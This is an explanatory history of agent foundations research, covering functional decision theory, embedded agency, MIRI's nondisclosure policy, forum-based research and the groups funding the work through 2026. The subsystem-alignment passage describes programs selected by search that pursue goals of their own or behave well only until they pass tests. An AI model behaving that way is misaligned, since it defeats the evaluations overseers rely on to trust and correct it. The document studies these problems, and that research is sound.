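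Demski conceded more about counterpossibles in general, calling the lack of an account of them a grave difficulty that would be damning if some other theory could avoid it. He thought none could, because physics is mathematical and imagining a different physical act therefore means imagining different mathematics. A reader replied that a physical model can include a well-defined change to its state at a given moment without any impossible mathematics. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument.

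### Acts, agents and policies

MacAskill thought much of the dispute came from an unclear question. Moral philosophers distinguish between a standard of right action and a method of deciding what to do. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a good player follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that does the most good, and that people do more good if they follow simple rules like keeping promises.

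CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that agents who follow FDT do better over their lives, which is a claim about methods of making decisions. MacAskill pointed out that the best method depends on the world. If followers of FDT were burned at the stake, for example, another method would be better. He added that the best method for a human would not be any of these theories, because nobody can do the calculations they require for every decision.

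MacAskill suggested applying CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma would then be the right act, but the right sort of person to be might be one who cooperates, if other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. MacAskill accepts that the best person would then not always do the best thing, a consequence Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to avoid.

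Demski replied that the distinction clarifies their argument but does not answer it. A follower of CDT would still often choose to switch to another theory, while a follower of FDT would not. He based the claim that FDT gets the most utility on UDT's standard, under which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value before the agent observes anything.

MacAskill found this implausible. If someone believes she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus, he thought she surely shouldn't order avocado because of her earlier beliefs. Demski answered that a policy can respond to information, as the best policy does in Dai's urn example. Even by her earlier beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to prefer" is better than "always order avocado".

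Demski thought the FDT paper had failed to explain this. It could have used a simple game tree with one player and some chance events, much like the absent-minded driver's trip. There, UDT chooses the plan that is best from the start, while CDT requires every part of the plan to be best from the point where it begins. This setting makes UDT's claim exact for one player, but it doesn't cover games between several agents or uncertainty about mathematics, the cases that most interested Yudkowsky and Soares.

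### The paper that a journal accepted

Soares and Levinstein presented FDT at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017). When they finished the paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2017) described Levinstein as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. The *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it by November 2019, when MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) noted that the journal had once come second in a vote on quality. The paper took up 30 pages of the May 2020 issue, with Levinstein's name now first (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

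The authors looked for cases in which they expected almost everyone to agree that CDT or EDT was wrong. They didn't start from Newcomb's problem because philosophers disagree about the right answer to it.

Their case against EDT is called XOR Blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who never lies finds out whether this is true, and sends her a letter if exactly one of these statements is correct:

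- She has no termites, and she will pay $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

EDT tells her to pay, because paying would prove that she has no termites. But whether she has termites doesn't depend on what she does. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone who always pays loses $1,000 in the other 90% of cases, or $900 on average. CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Soares and Levinstein chose this case over the smoking lesion because the smoking lesion requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires, and defenders of EDT had a standard reply to it.

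Their case against CDT is a version of Death in Damascus. The agent's life is worth $1,000 to her, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death always predicts where she will be. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But once she expects to flee, she thinks Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, so fleeing looks less attractive. On Joyce's version of CDT, she should keep adjusting until both options are worth the same, which happens at $499.50 each, when she is 50.05% sure of staying. She therefore pays to flee almost half the time and always dies.

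Arif Ahmed had made this worse by adding a coin that Death can't predict. Using the coin would give her a real 50% chance of survival. But she already calculates as if she had about a 50% chance, so CDT tells her not to pay even $1 for the coin, although she knows that Death will find her without it. An FDT agent knows that Death will be wherever her decision takes her, so she uses the coin if she can get it, and otherwise stays and saves the fare.

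Levinstein and Soares made a narrower case for FDT, claiming that it solved both sets of counterexamples, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that it did best in all fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also discussed Joyce's method and the unpredictable coin, but left out the technical details of the method. The anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains each step of Joyce's method and his reasons for it, and where he and Frank Arntzenius disagree about what CDT then recommends. It also discusses Murder Lesion, an alleged counterexample to FDT.

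The new paper didn't solve the problem of counterpossibles. The manuscript acknowledges that a full statement of FDT needs an account of counterpossibles and of when two algorithms are similar. It leaves both to future work on the grounds that FDT's verdicts are clear in the cases it discusses. The published abstract is more cautious than the manuscript's because it no longer calls the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal". It also omits a sentence about what a full statement of FDT would need, so people who read only the abstract won't see that limitation.

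So a leading philosophy journal published the theory even though it was unfinished and one of the authors was a MIRI researcher. The paper had an academic co-author, made a smaller claim and discussed other people's work more closely than the rejected one, and it may well have had more sympathetic referees. Two papers aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered. The manuscript omits the authors' names and the workshop version's references to Dai and Yudkowsky, so Levinstein's academic position shouldn't have impressed the referees directly, though a curious referee could have found out who wrote it from the public workshop version. His training may have mattered more, since he knew what such referees expect. One rejection also can't prove much about prejudice, because the best journals reject more than 95% of submissions.

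### After 2020

The publication of Levinstein and Soares's paper gave philosophers a version of FDT to cite and criticise in their own journals, but it did not settle the argument. MacAskill had read a revised version of the paper before he wrote his critique, and still thought FDT in its current form had fatal problems. Levinstein and Soares's case against CDT relies on Ahmed's coin, and some causal theorists, including Schwarz, deny that CDT gives the wrong answer in such examples. At least one academic writer on the coin has treated FDT as one of several attempts to fix a fault that CDT may not have.

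Surveys of philosophers can't show how much support FDT gained. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and followers of EDT and FDT would both take one.

Some academic work is close to FDT without adopting it. One commenter on MacAskill's note thought that the philosopher Brian Hedden's "counterfactual decision theory" looked like a version of FDT. If A causes B, then B does not cause A, but statements about what would have happened can run both ways. If the agent had chosen differently, so would her simulation, and vice versa. Schwarz had made a related point in his report. The philosopher John Collins had already argued that "causal decision theory" was a poor name, because many versions of it are defined by what would happen if the agent acted, with no mention of causes. Schwarz said that if FDT were only a claim about what would happen if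 she acted, its authors should present it as a special case of CDT. Philosophers could then have discussed it as one more view of what would happen if an agent acted, although he thought the blackmail case ruled this out.

Much of the later debate took place on forums. Posts that link to MacAskill's note include *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). These come from a list of posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which does not cover journals. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* appeared on both sites in June 2026 and scored 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum and −13 on LessWrong.

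## Embedded agency and publication on forums, 2018–2023

While philosophers were refereeing functional decision theory, MIRI's researchers were looking for a better way to explain what their problems had in common. Demski and Garrabrant offered one in *Embedded Agency*, which they published as a series of posts on MIRI's blog and on forums in autumn 2018, and as a single paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2019. Most of the problems came from the 2014 agenda, but *Embedded Agency* presented them as parts of one question: how can an agent like Emmy, who is part of her own world, reason and act well?

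### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant thought that theorists already understood agents like Alexei, the video-game player, because Marcus Hutter had described one, called AIXI. At each step, AIXI acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward by some final step.

It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing the observations and rewards. A program *l* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. To choose an action, AIXI does the following:

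1. It discards every program that would not have produced what it has seen so far.
2. It lists the futures that could follow each action, and weights each future by adding up 2⁻ˡ for all the remaining programs that would produce it.
3. It multiplies the total reward in each future by the future's weight, and takes the action with the highest sum, assuming that it will keep choosing this way.

AIXI predicts very well. If it gives another prediction method a starting weight of 1/1,024, then however long it runs, it assigns what actually happened at least 1/1,024 as much probability as that method does. This holds even if no program describes the world exactly. But the known proofs that AIXI also acts well assumed that the true environment was among those it considers.

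No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI cannot be one of the programs it considers as models of its world. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because the agents are made of different stuff from their world. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world, while Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, is smaller than hers. They accept that AIXI is impractical, since a theorist can learn from a model that nobody would ever run.

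### Four problems and their nearest fields

Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

In decision theory, which belongs mainly to philosophy, the question is how Emmy can choose at all when her world contains her and may contain copies of her or people who can predict her. Updateless decision theory (UDT) handles some of these cases well. In one example, Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. Under UDT, she hides the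 low card. But UDT assumes that the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

Research on embedded world-models is about how an agent can understand a world too big to fit in its head. The nearest fields are statistics and logic. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and rules them out as evidence arrives, so the truth has to be on the list. In a forum discussion, one researcher described what can happen if it isn't. A gambler bets on a coin, winning $2 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He assumes the coin has a fixed bias, but his opponent controls how it lands. The gambler loses every round, but the results look like those of a fair coin, so he always thinks the next bet is a good one. A model can also change the world it describes. If road builders look at a map of their unfinished road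 and deliberately build it differently, no map of the road can be accurate.

Robust delegation is closest to economics. It concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor, or grows into one. This resembles the principal–agent problem, in which one person relies on another to act for them. Here the successor may be far more intelligent than its maker, and the maker may not be able to say exactly what it wants. A successor that aims at a rough measure of the goal is subject to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when people use it for control. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will usually be disappointed, because height is an imperfect guide to ability. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause. A powerful search can also find extreme cases where the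 measure no longer works, or other agents who manipulate it.

One partial remedy is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Its designer specifies a set of options that are fairly safe on average, and the agent picks at random from the fraction *f* that score highest on its measure. If the measure is wrong by an average of *c* over the whole set, it will overrate the agent's pick by at most *c*/*f* on average. With an average error of $1 and a fraction of 1%, the limit is $100. But it is unclear how the designer would find such a set, and a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

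Subsystem alignment, the part of embedded agency closest to machine learning, is about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. Engineers often find a good program by searching through many candidates, and the search may select one that pursues a goal of its own. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, for example, but people want many other things. A program might also behave well only until it has passed its tests. Suppose a program is safe only if it never prints a 0. Some programs print 1s for a long time before printing a 0, and the longest possible delay grows with program length faster than any computable function, so testing alone may never be enough.

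A philosophy department might hire someone to work on Newcomb's problem, and a machine learning group might hire someone to work on programs with goals of their own, but neither would have much reason to hire for both. Dividing the problems between departments would also hide how they affect each other. UDT, for instance, asks an agent's earlier self to choose how to respond to every possible observation, and there are far more such policies than there are acts. This solution in decision theory creates a delegation problem, because the agent must rely on a less capable self. That is a good reason for the same people to study all four problems, but not for them to do so outside universities. The TARK conferences had been bringing several of these fields together since 1986.

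### The five-and-ten problem

An embedded agent can have trouble choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill even if it wants as much money as possible. If it can reason about its own code, it may work out which bill it will take. It then has to evaluate taking the other bill, which it knows it won't do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires the probability of each outcome given that action, but the action has probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

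Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes $5 when it could have taken $10. The agent knows its own code and the world's, and the world pays it whichever amount it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets *x*, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is more than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

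Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". The agent can prove each of these steps:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find it.
2. Since $5 is more than nothing, the agent will then take the $5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It won't take the $10, so the second half of S is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.
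5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, it follows that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent hasn't made a logical mistake. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of the first statement spurious. More thought won't help the agent, and it will never learn from experience that the $10 was worth more, because it never takes the $10.

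Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default choice. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first and acted on them would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that doing so pays $10. But if the world's code were more complicated and paid out in the same way, the spurious proof could be shorter.

Making the agent less certain of what it will do often doesn't help either. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will keep turning left because it expects turning right to go badly, since a damaged agent does many things badly. Another remedy is for the agent to act at random occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. But an act may have different results when it is part of a policy. A security guard who steals once, at random,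 may get away with it, but an employer who is a good judge of character will never hire someone who steals whenever she can.

People choosing between $5 and $10 have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who is sure she will take it may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, for example that she would have gone blind, but this does no harm because the $5 still looks worse. The problem also looks easy to the person who poses it, because describing a world in which different agents could be placed already separates the agent from the world. An agent inside the world has to draw that line itself, and Demski and Garrabrant thought nobody had explained how people do this.

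### MIRI stops sharing most of its results

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) covered *Embedded Agency* and a decision not to publish most new results. Soares (2018) explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Under it, results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares's main reason was that he thought explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders would slow MIRI down, when humanity might have little time before somebody built a dangerously capable AI system. He also worried that insights into controlling such systems might help people build them, since it is hard to predict what an idea will lead to. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas because of this, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist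 Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into a few equations.

Nate Soares expected MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default to make it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, reduce outside criticism, and leave MIRI with less to show donors. MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier partly because it had needed money and outreach more.

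According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the nondisclosure policy covered its research overall but in practice mostly affected a new line of work that involved writing experimental software. Some work on embedded agency remained public. MIRI's 2018 fundraising post listed examples but described them as relatively small. Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about agents that trust their successors, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

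MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy made it harder to settle the disagreement over its work. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been able to read the papers and explain why they were unimpressed. After 2018, outsiders often had to take MIRI's word that its unpublished research contained ideas later researchers could develop.

### For and against working on forums

A large part of the public work appeared on forums, and Wei Dai defended this way of doing research in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019). He had noticed that his best ideas came from participating in mailing lists and forums, though he was embarrassed to tell people that as an "independent researcher" he mostly commented on other people's posts. Commenting felt more like play than work to him. Wanting to avoid stupid questions motivated him to learn background he lacked, and following many discussions sometimes let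 him combine other people's partial ideas, as he had with UDT.

Forums also suit work that doesn't fit an existing literature. Demski and Garrabrant could discuss four fields in one illustrated series without showing referees in any of them how it advanced their subject. Soares made a related complaint that academic AI had no venue for papers whose main result is that the authors are a little less confused than before. He said that such results usually sound obvious once stated. He apologised that his papers for academic publication explained poorly what had confused him. This may be partly why he had expected conference reviewers not to see what problem *Inductive Coherence* was meant to solve.

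In the comments on Dai's post, another researcher wrote that many fields have plenty of ideas, and that the most useful contribution is often the long, solitary work of showing that one of them is right. People on a forum could debate the population of a city, but a census would settle the question. The researcher added that two people may come to agree only after an exchange too long and winding to help later readers much. Even so, the researcher thought that taking part in forums was the better strategy in AI alignment, which seemed to lack ideas more than papers. Dai replied that people could still write up their discussions afterwards. LessWrong's staff wanted to make this easier, but one of them later said that attempts to turn comment threads directly into posts had mostly not worked well.

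Readers of forum posts often make good criticisms, as they did of timeless decision theory (TDT), but forums have no referees with a duty to check proofs and look for earlier work. An outside reviewer did both for MIRI's online learning paper in 2016.

Forum posts also do little for an academic career, which depends on refereed publications and citations. A post can reach more readers than a journal article. One regular commenter said he had met a man who had probably read more words by him than by William MacAskill. But such readership is hard to show on a job application. Dai suggested that organisations could pay or recognise people for taking part in forums, but he knew of none that explicitly did so.

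Alex Altair, who began working independently on agent foundations in 2022, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he was at roughly the stage of someone starting a doctorate. He had no advisers or teammates, so he kept a log to check how he was spending his time. He thought he should have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year.

### Mathematics, science or philosophy

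Researchers also disagreed about what standard the work should meet. Demski and Garrabrant compared it to science, and most other research on AI alignment to engineering. They started from whatever confused them, rather than from what a system must do, as an engineer would. They described embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle, but curiosity wasn't their ultimate reason for choosing it. They worried that developers would try to build powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts of agency, and would not find better ones just by making the systems more capable. They weren't predicting that an AI system would one day take $5 instead of $10 and cause an accident.

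Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, placed the field between mathematics and science. Its researchers use mathematics to understand something in the real world, but they don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair couldn't think of an experiment that would help him, because the powerful agents he is concerned about don't exist yet and he thought existing AI models didn't show the behaviour he wanted to understand. He believed he already had enough information about agents from ordinary life and from talking to other researchers. He took Alan Turing as his example, who developed the theory of computation in the 1930s by thinking rather than by running experiments.

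In a reply longer than the post, an anonymous commenter argued that theories of agency can be tested on humans and current AI models, and that there is little reason to trust a theory about anything more powerful if it applies to neither. The commenter added that computation might be unusual in having such a neat theory, and asked why people concerned about AI safety should give agent foundations money or status if it was just an attractive branch of mathematics. Another participant answered that much of science started with thought, as with Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The commenter replied that those theories had succeeded only because scientists went on to test and correct them.

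The critic's strongest point was about existing systems, and Altair partly conceded it. When someone compared agent foundations to string theory, he replied that he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. If his theory can do that, experiments on those systems can show that it is wrong.

In a dialogue with a writer called Elizabeth, Altair said that the field was more like mathematics than science, and that he wasn't sure what it would mean for it to have a paradigm. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) drew on the discussion of Altair's post and concluded that the question wasn't well settled. Another forum post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, likened the field to the tradition of Hegel and Heidegger, though not as a criticism. It argued that regulation to prevent superintelligence was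 far more important than any safety research, and that without such regulation practical safety techniques would probably contribute to bad outcomes, so it made sense for some people to prefer theory.

Altair chose problems that might plausibly help with the risks from AI, but he thought one more person would generally do more good by working to slow AI development. He worked on theory because he was better at it.

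### Academic work on embedded agents

Some academic researchers have since taken up embeddedness, mostly by studying AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures exactly and prove that they occur. Cole Wyeth is at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter, AIXI's inventor, is at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. They focused on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions and perceptions as parts of a single history. Ordinary AIXI predicts only how the world will respond to its actions. The variant also has beliefs about what it will do, as Emmy does, and such beliefs cause the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

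*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why AIXI fails when its environment contains another AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behavior can't be approximated that way. Each AIXI therefore excludes any environment that contains the other, and assigns probability zero to the one it is actually in. This is the grain of truth problem, which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had solved with reflective oracles.

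*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) credits embedded agency as the inspiration for one of its three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, and a model of the agent predicts actions from observations. The joint model predicts actions and observations together, with no input from outside. It treats two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every future sequence of actions and observations, so it keeps only the information needed for prediction.

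These papers mostly concern how to model a world that contains the agent. This is the part of embedded agency closest to statistics and learning theory, where Hutter's work already had academic readers. Some academics also use the forums; Wyeth, for example, commented on Altair's post.

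## Institutions that took up the work, 2024–2026

MIRI's agent foundations researchers left in June 2024, and it no longer had a team working on embedded agency by the time Wyeth and Hutter worked out how AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Two of the former MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant, joined Resolution, a much larger nonprofit, in 2026. Universities, smaller groups and the British government supported other parts of the work or closely related subjects.

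### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI (2024) said in a January strategy update that it had concentrated on agent foundations since 2013, while also trying to influence the young field of AI alignment elsewhere. Its new top priority was to persuade the public and governments. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI said it would continue to support some technical research.

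Two months later, MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. MIRI explained that, because AI had progressed so quickly, this kind of work was no longer likely to produce significant results in the time available.

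MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or fiscally sponsoring it, which would have meant handling administration for an independent group with its own restricted funds. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with another research group, AI Impacts. The leaders decided that parting made the most sense.

MIRI does not seem to have been short of money. In December 2024 it reported that it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and had held no formal fundraiser since 2019. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and more in 2025. It had not needed donations partly because it had scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. The team therefore left late in MIRI's longer withdrawal from technical work.

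Some readers of the newsletter questioned the decision. One asked why an organisation that wanted a long halt to AI development would not fund research that a halt would allow time for. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it was good that the research existed. The newsletter had attributed the decision to a lack of time, but this reply suggests that the leaders would have had doubts even with more time.

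Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team. This reader came to think that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, free to raise money and set its agenda, than in one that had lost hope in their work. The reader was trying to find them a fiscal sponsor, but the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Someone else doubted that they needed a shared agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. It was also suggested that, without MIRI, the team could more easily raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

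In August 2024 Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications had taken up more since. He had not yet secured funding, so he set up a page for small regular donations, which he didn't expect to become his main income.

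In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post, an employee gave a personal opinion that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time", saying that it had produced a great deal of good research and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among AI researchers more widely. This judgement is not impartial, since another commenter had just asked why donors should choose MIRI over other organisations. By autumn 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's website were mostly about policy. They included a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance and the launch of a news service called AI StopWatch.

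### University posts

Academics had worked on particular strands throughout this period. The main examples are:

| Institution | People | Strand | Nearest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian National University | Hutter; Leike, whose thesis is from 2016 | AIXI, reflective oracles and the grain of truth | Computer science |
| University of Waterloo | Wyeth, who published with Hutter in 2025 | AIXI as an embedded agent | Computer science |
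| Carnegie Mellon University | Conitzer, who published with Cooper and Oesterheld in 2024 | Program equilibrium | Computer science |
| Rutgers University and the University of Illinois | Levinstein, who worked with Soares from 2017 | Functional decision theory | Philosophy |
| University of Oxford | The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024 | The version of updateless decision theory for anthropic problems | Philosophy |

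Most of these people worked on topics that already had a name in their own field, such as program equilibrium, reinforcement learning or decision theory. None of them needed a department to recognise agent foundations as a subject. The weakness is that the work depends on individuals. If Levinstein retired, a philosophy department might want another decision theorist but would have no particular reason to look for one who works on functional decision theory (FDT).

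Some of them also moved to industry or nonprofits. Leike later led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and both left the company in 2024. By August 2026, Caspar Oesterheld, who designed the program that cooperates by simulating its opponent, was at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

Oesterheld spoke that month at a summer school in Toronto, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026). The foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate. The school had 45 participants, and its speakers came from the University of Toronto, the Hebrew University, the National University of Singapore and Google DeepMind. Oesterheld discussed how AI agents can settle on a good outcome when a game has several equilibria. Barasz and colleagues had said that programs like FairBot would not solve this problem.

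One of the approaches he recommended improves the outcome without anyone predicting which equilibrium the agents will choose. Suppose two companies each send an AI agent to divide a $100 profit, and failure to agree leads to a lawsuit that costs each company $30. Beforehand, the companies tell both agents to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to replace any lawsuit with arbitration that costs each side $5. Each company then saves $25 if the agents would have gone to court, and nothing changes if they would have agreed. The hard part is ensuring that the agents bargain as before, since a cheaper failure might lead them to take a tougher line.

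Economists and computer scientists already study bargaining and equilibrium. This may be why the game-theory strand has found university partners more easily than research on counterpossibles, which has no comparable group of specialists in computer science.

### Small groups and a conference

Several small organisations have supported agent foundations outside universities. Orthogonal, a nonprofit based in Europe, said it would focus on agent foundations and hoped to make significant progress within months or years. Alex Altair started alone and went on to lead a research group called Dovetail.

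The nonprofit ALTER (2024) hosted infra-Bayesian research and also worked on subjects such as the detection of new diseases. Infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem of a reasoner whose hypotheses don't include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability, and each hypothesis must give a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that specify only some of these probabilities. It then chooses the act with the best guaranteed result, whatever the unspecified probabilities are.

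This would help the gambler who keeps betting on a coin that his opponent controls. If he allowed for every way the coin could land, he would see that at worst he loses $1 by betting and nothing by staying out, so he would stop. But an agent that prepares for the worst will also turn down some good bets.

In its 2024 mid-year update, ALTER said it was separating the infra-Bayesian work from the rest of the organisation. It was also excited about new funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, for mathematical AI research.

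Iliad planned to hold *Agent Foundations 2026*, the third conference in its series, at Carnegie Mellon over five days in March 2026, with about 35 places. The topics were decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality. Most of these would have suited the Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge (TARK) conferences. The university provided the venue, a much smaller commitment than hiring someone to do the research.

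RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* describes a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. Cryptographers turned the vague idea of a secure message into exact definitions of what an attacker must be unable to learn, then designed methods that meet them. RESI's founders want to do the same for AI safety. They also value proofs that a goal is impossible, which may show that researchers need to state the problem differently.

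MIRI also wanted exact definitions, but it chose problems that existing methods did not suit. RESI has the advantage of methods that have already worked in cryptography. It is uncertain whether they will carry over to AI, because cryptographers can usually define a successful attack, while good behavior in an AI system is much harder to define.

### Resolution

The largest new organisation, Resolution, began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to work on alignment at the nonprofit Timaeus. Two weeks later, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organisation was changing its name because a friend had launched a software verification company called Sequent a month before. Resolution merged with Timaeus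 soon afterwards.

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants good reasons to expect it to be safe. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar case in 2014, arguing that tests can't cover every situation a very capable system might meet. Resolution hopes to find these reasons by improving the scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, and by proving that a training method will make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if developers use enough time and data.

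Its founders don't expect to prove this for real neural networks. They would prove it under simplifying assumptions about training, then try to make actual training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Like the results in *Inductive Coherence*, these proofs would describe what happens when some quantity is large enough, so they might not show how safe a system is after a limited amount of training. The founders acknowledge that even a formal proof would leave room for doubt, and they plan to test their theories by experiment.

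When it launched, Resolution listed agent foundations under game theory, alongside open-source game theory (the study of programs that read each other's code) and mechanism design (the design of rules that lead self-interested players to good outcomes). It expected these subjects to help one another. In the training method called debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who has won. Game theorists might show that the debate has a safe equilibrium, but this is useless if training never reaches it, and determining whether it does requires a theory of learning. Kalai and Lehrer studied a similar question in repeated games.

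The founders also wanted one large organisation for this reason. If groups in different organisations share their ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six chances to learn from each other. Demski and Garrabrant had made a similar point about the four problems of embedded agency, where solving one can create difficulties for another.

Resolution later set up a dedicated team, which Jeremy Gillen presents as a continuation of MIRI's in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Its first members are Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on what concepts are, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. Gillen says that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but that AI researchers cannot. He hopes new theory will help them ask more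 exact questions about how a superintelligent system would behave after learning a great deal, modifying itself and dealing with other agents.

Gillen gives curiosity as a second motive. The questions overlap with ones that philosophers, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied, and he thinks people who care only about reducing risk easily drift away from the deepest confusions.

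He agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Like MIRI, he generally thinks delaying or stopping the race to build it matters more than technical safety research. But he thinks it is still worth adding to the knowledge alignment will need. He also hopes to use AI to speed up the research, though he isn't sure how much it will help. If it helps a lot, the argument that there is too little time weakens.

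Gillen's reservation about joining was that Resolution's plan to automate much of its research might lead to discoveries that make AI systems more capable in general. His best guess was that the automation would only make good use of abilities AI systems already have. He added that the team's decision to join was not an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

### Money and staff at Resolution

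Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI in 2016, awarded Resolution a $160 million grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with the founders.

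In 2016 the same funder gave MIRI $500,000 after a detailed review. That grant is not directly comparable to the 2026 one, which pays for research on many subjects. Resolution has not announced how much will go to agent foundations. Its founders also had established reputations, particularly Irving, who helped develop the method AI companies most commonly use to train models on human preferences. The 2026 grant is therefore good evidence that the funder trusts Resolution's leaders and wants more theoretical research, but weak evidence that the funder has changed its mind about MIRI's agenda.

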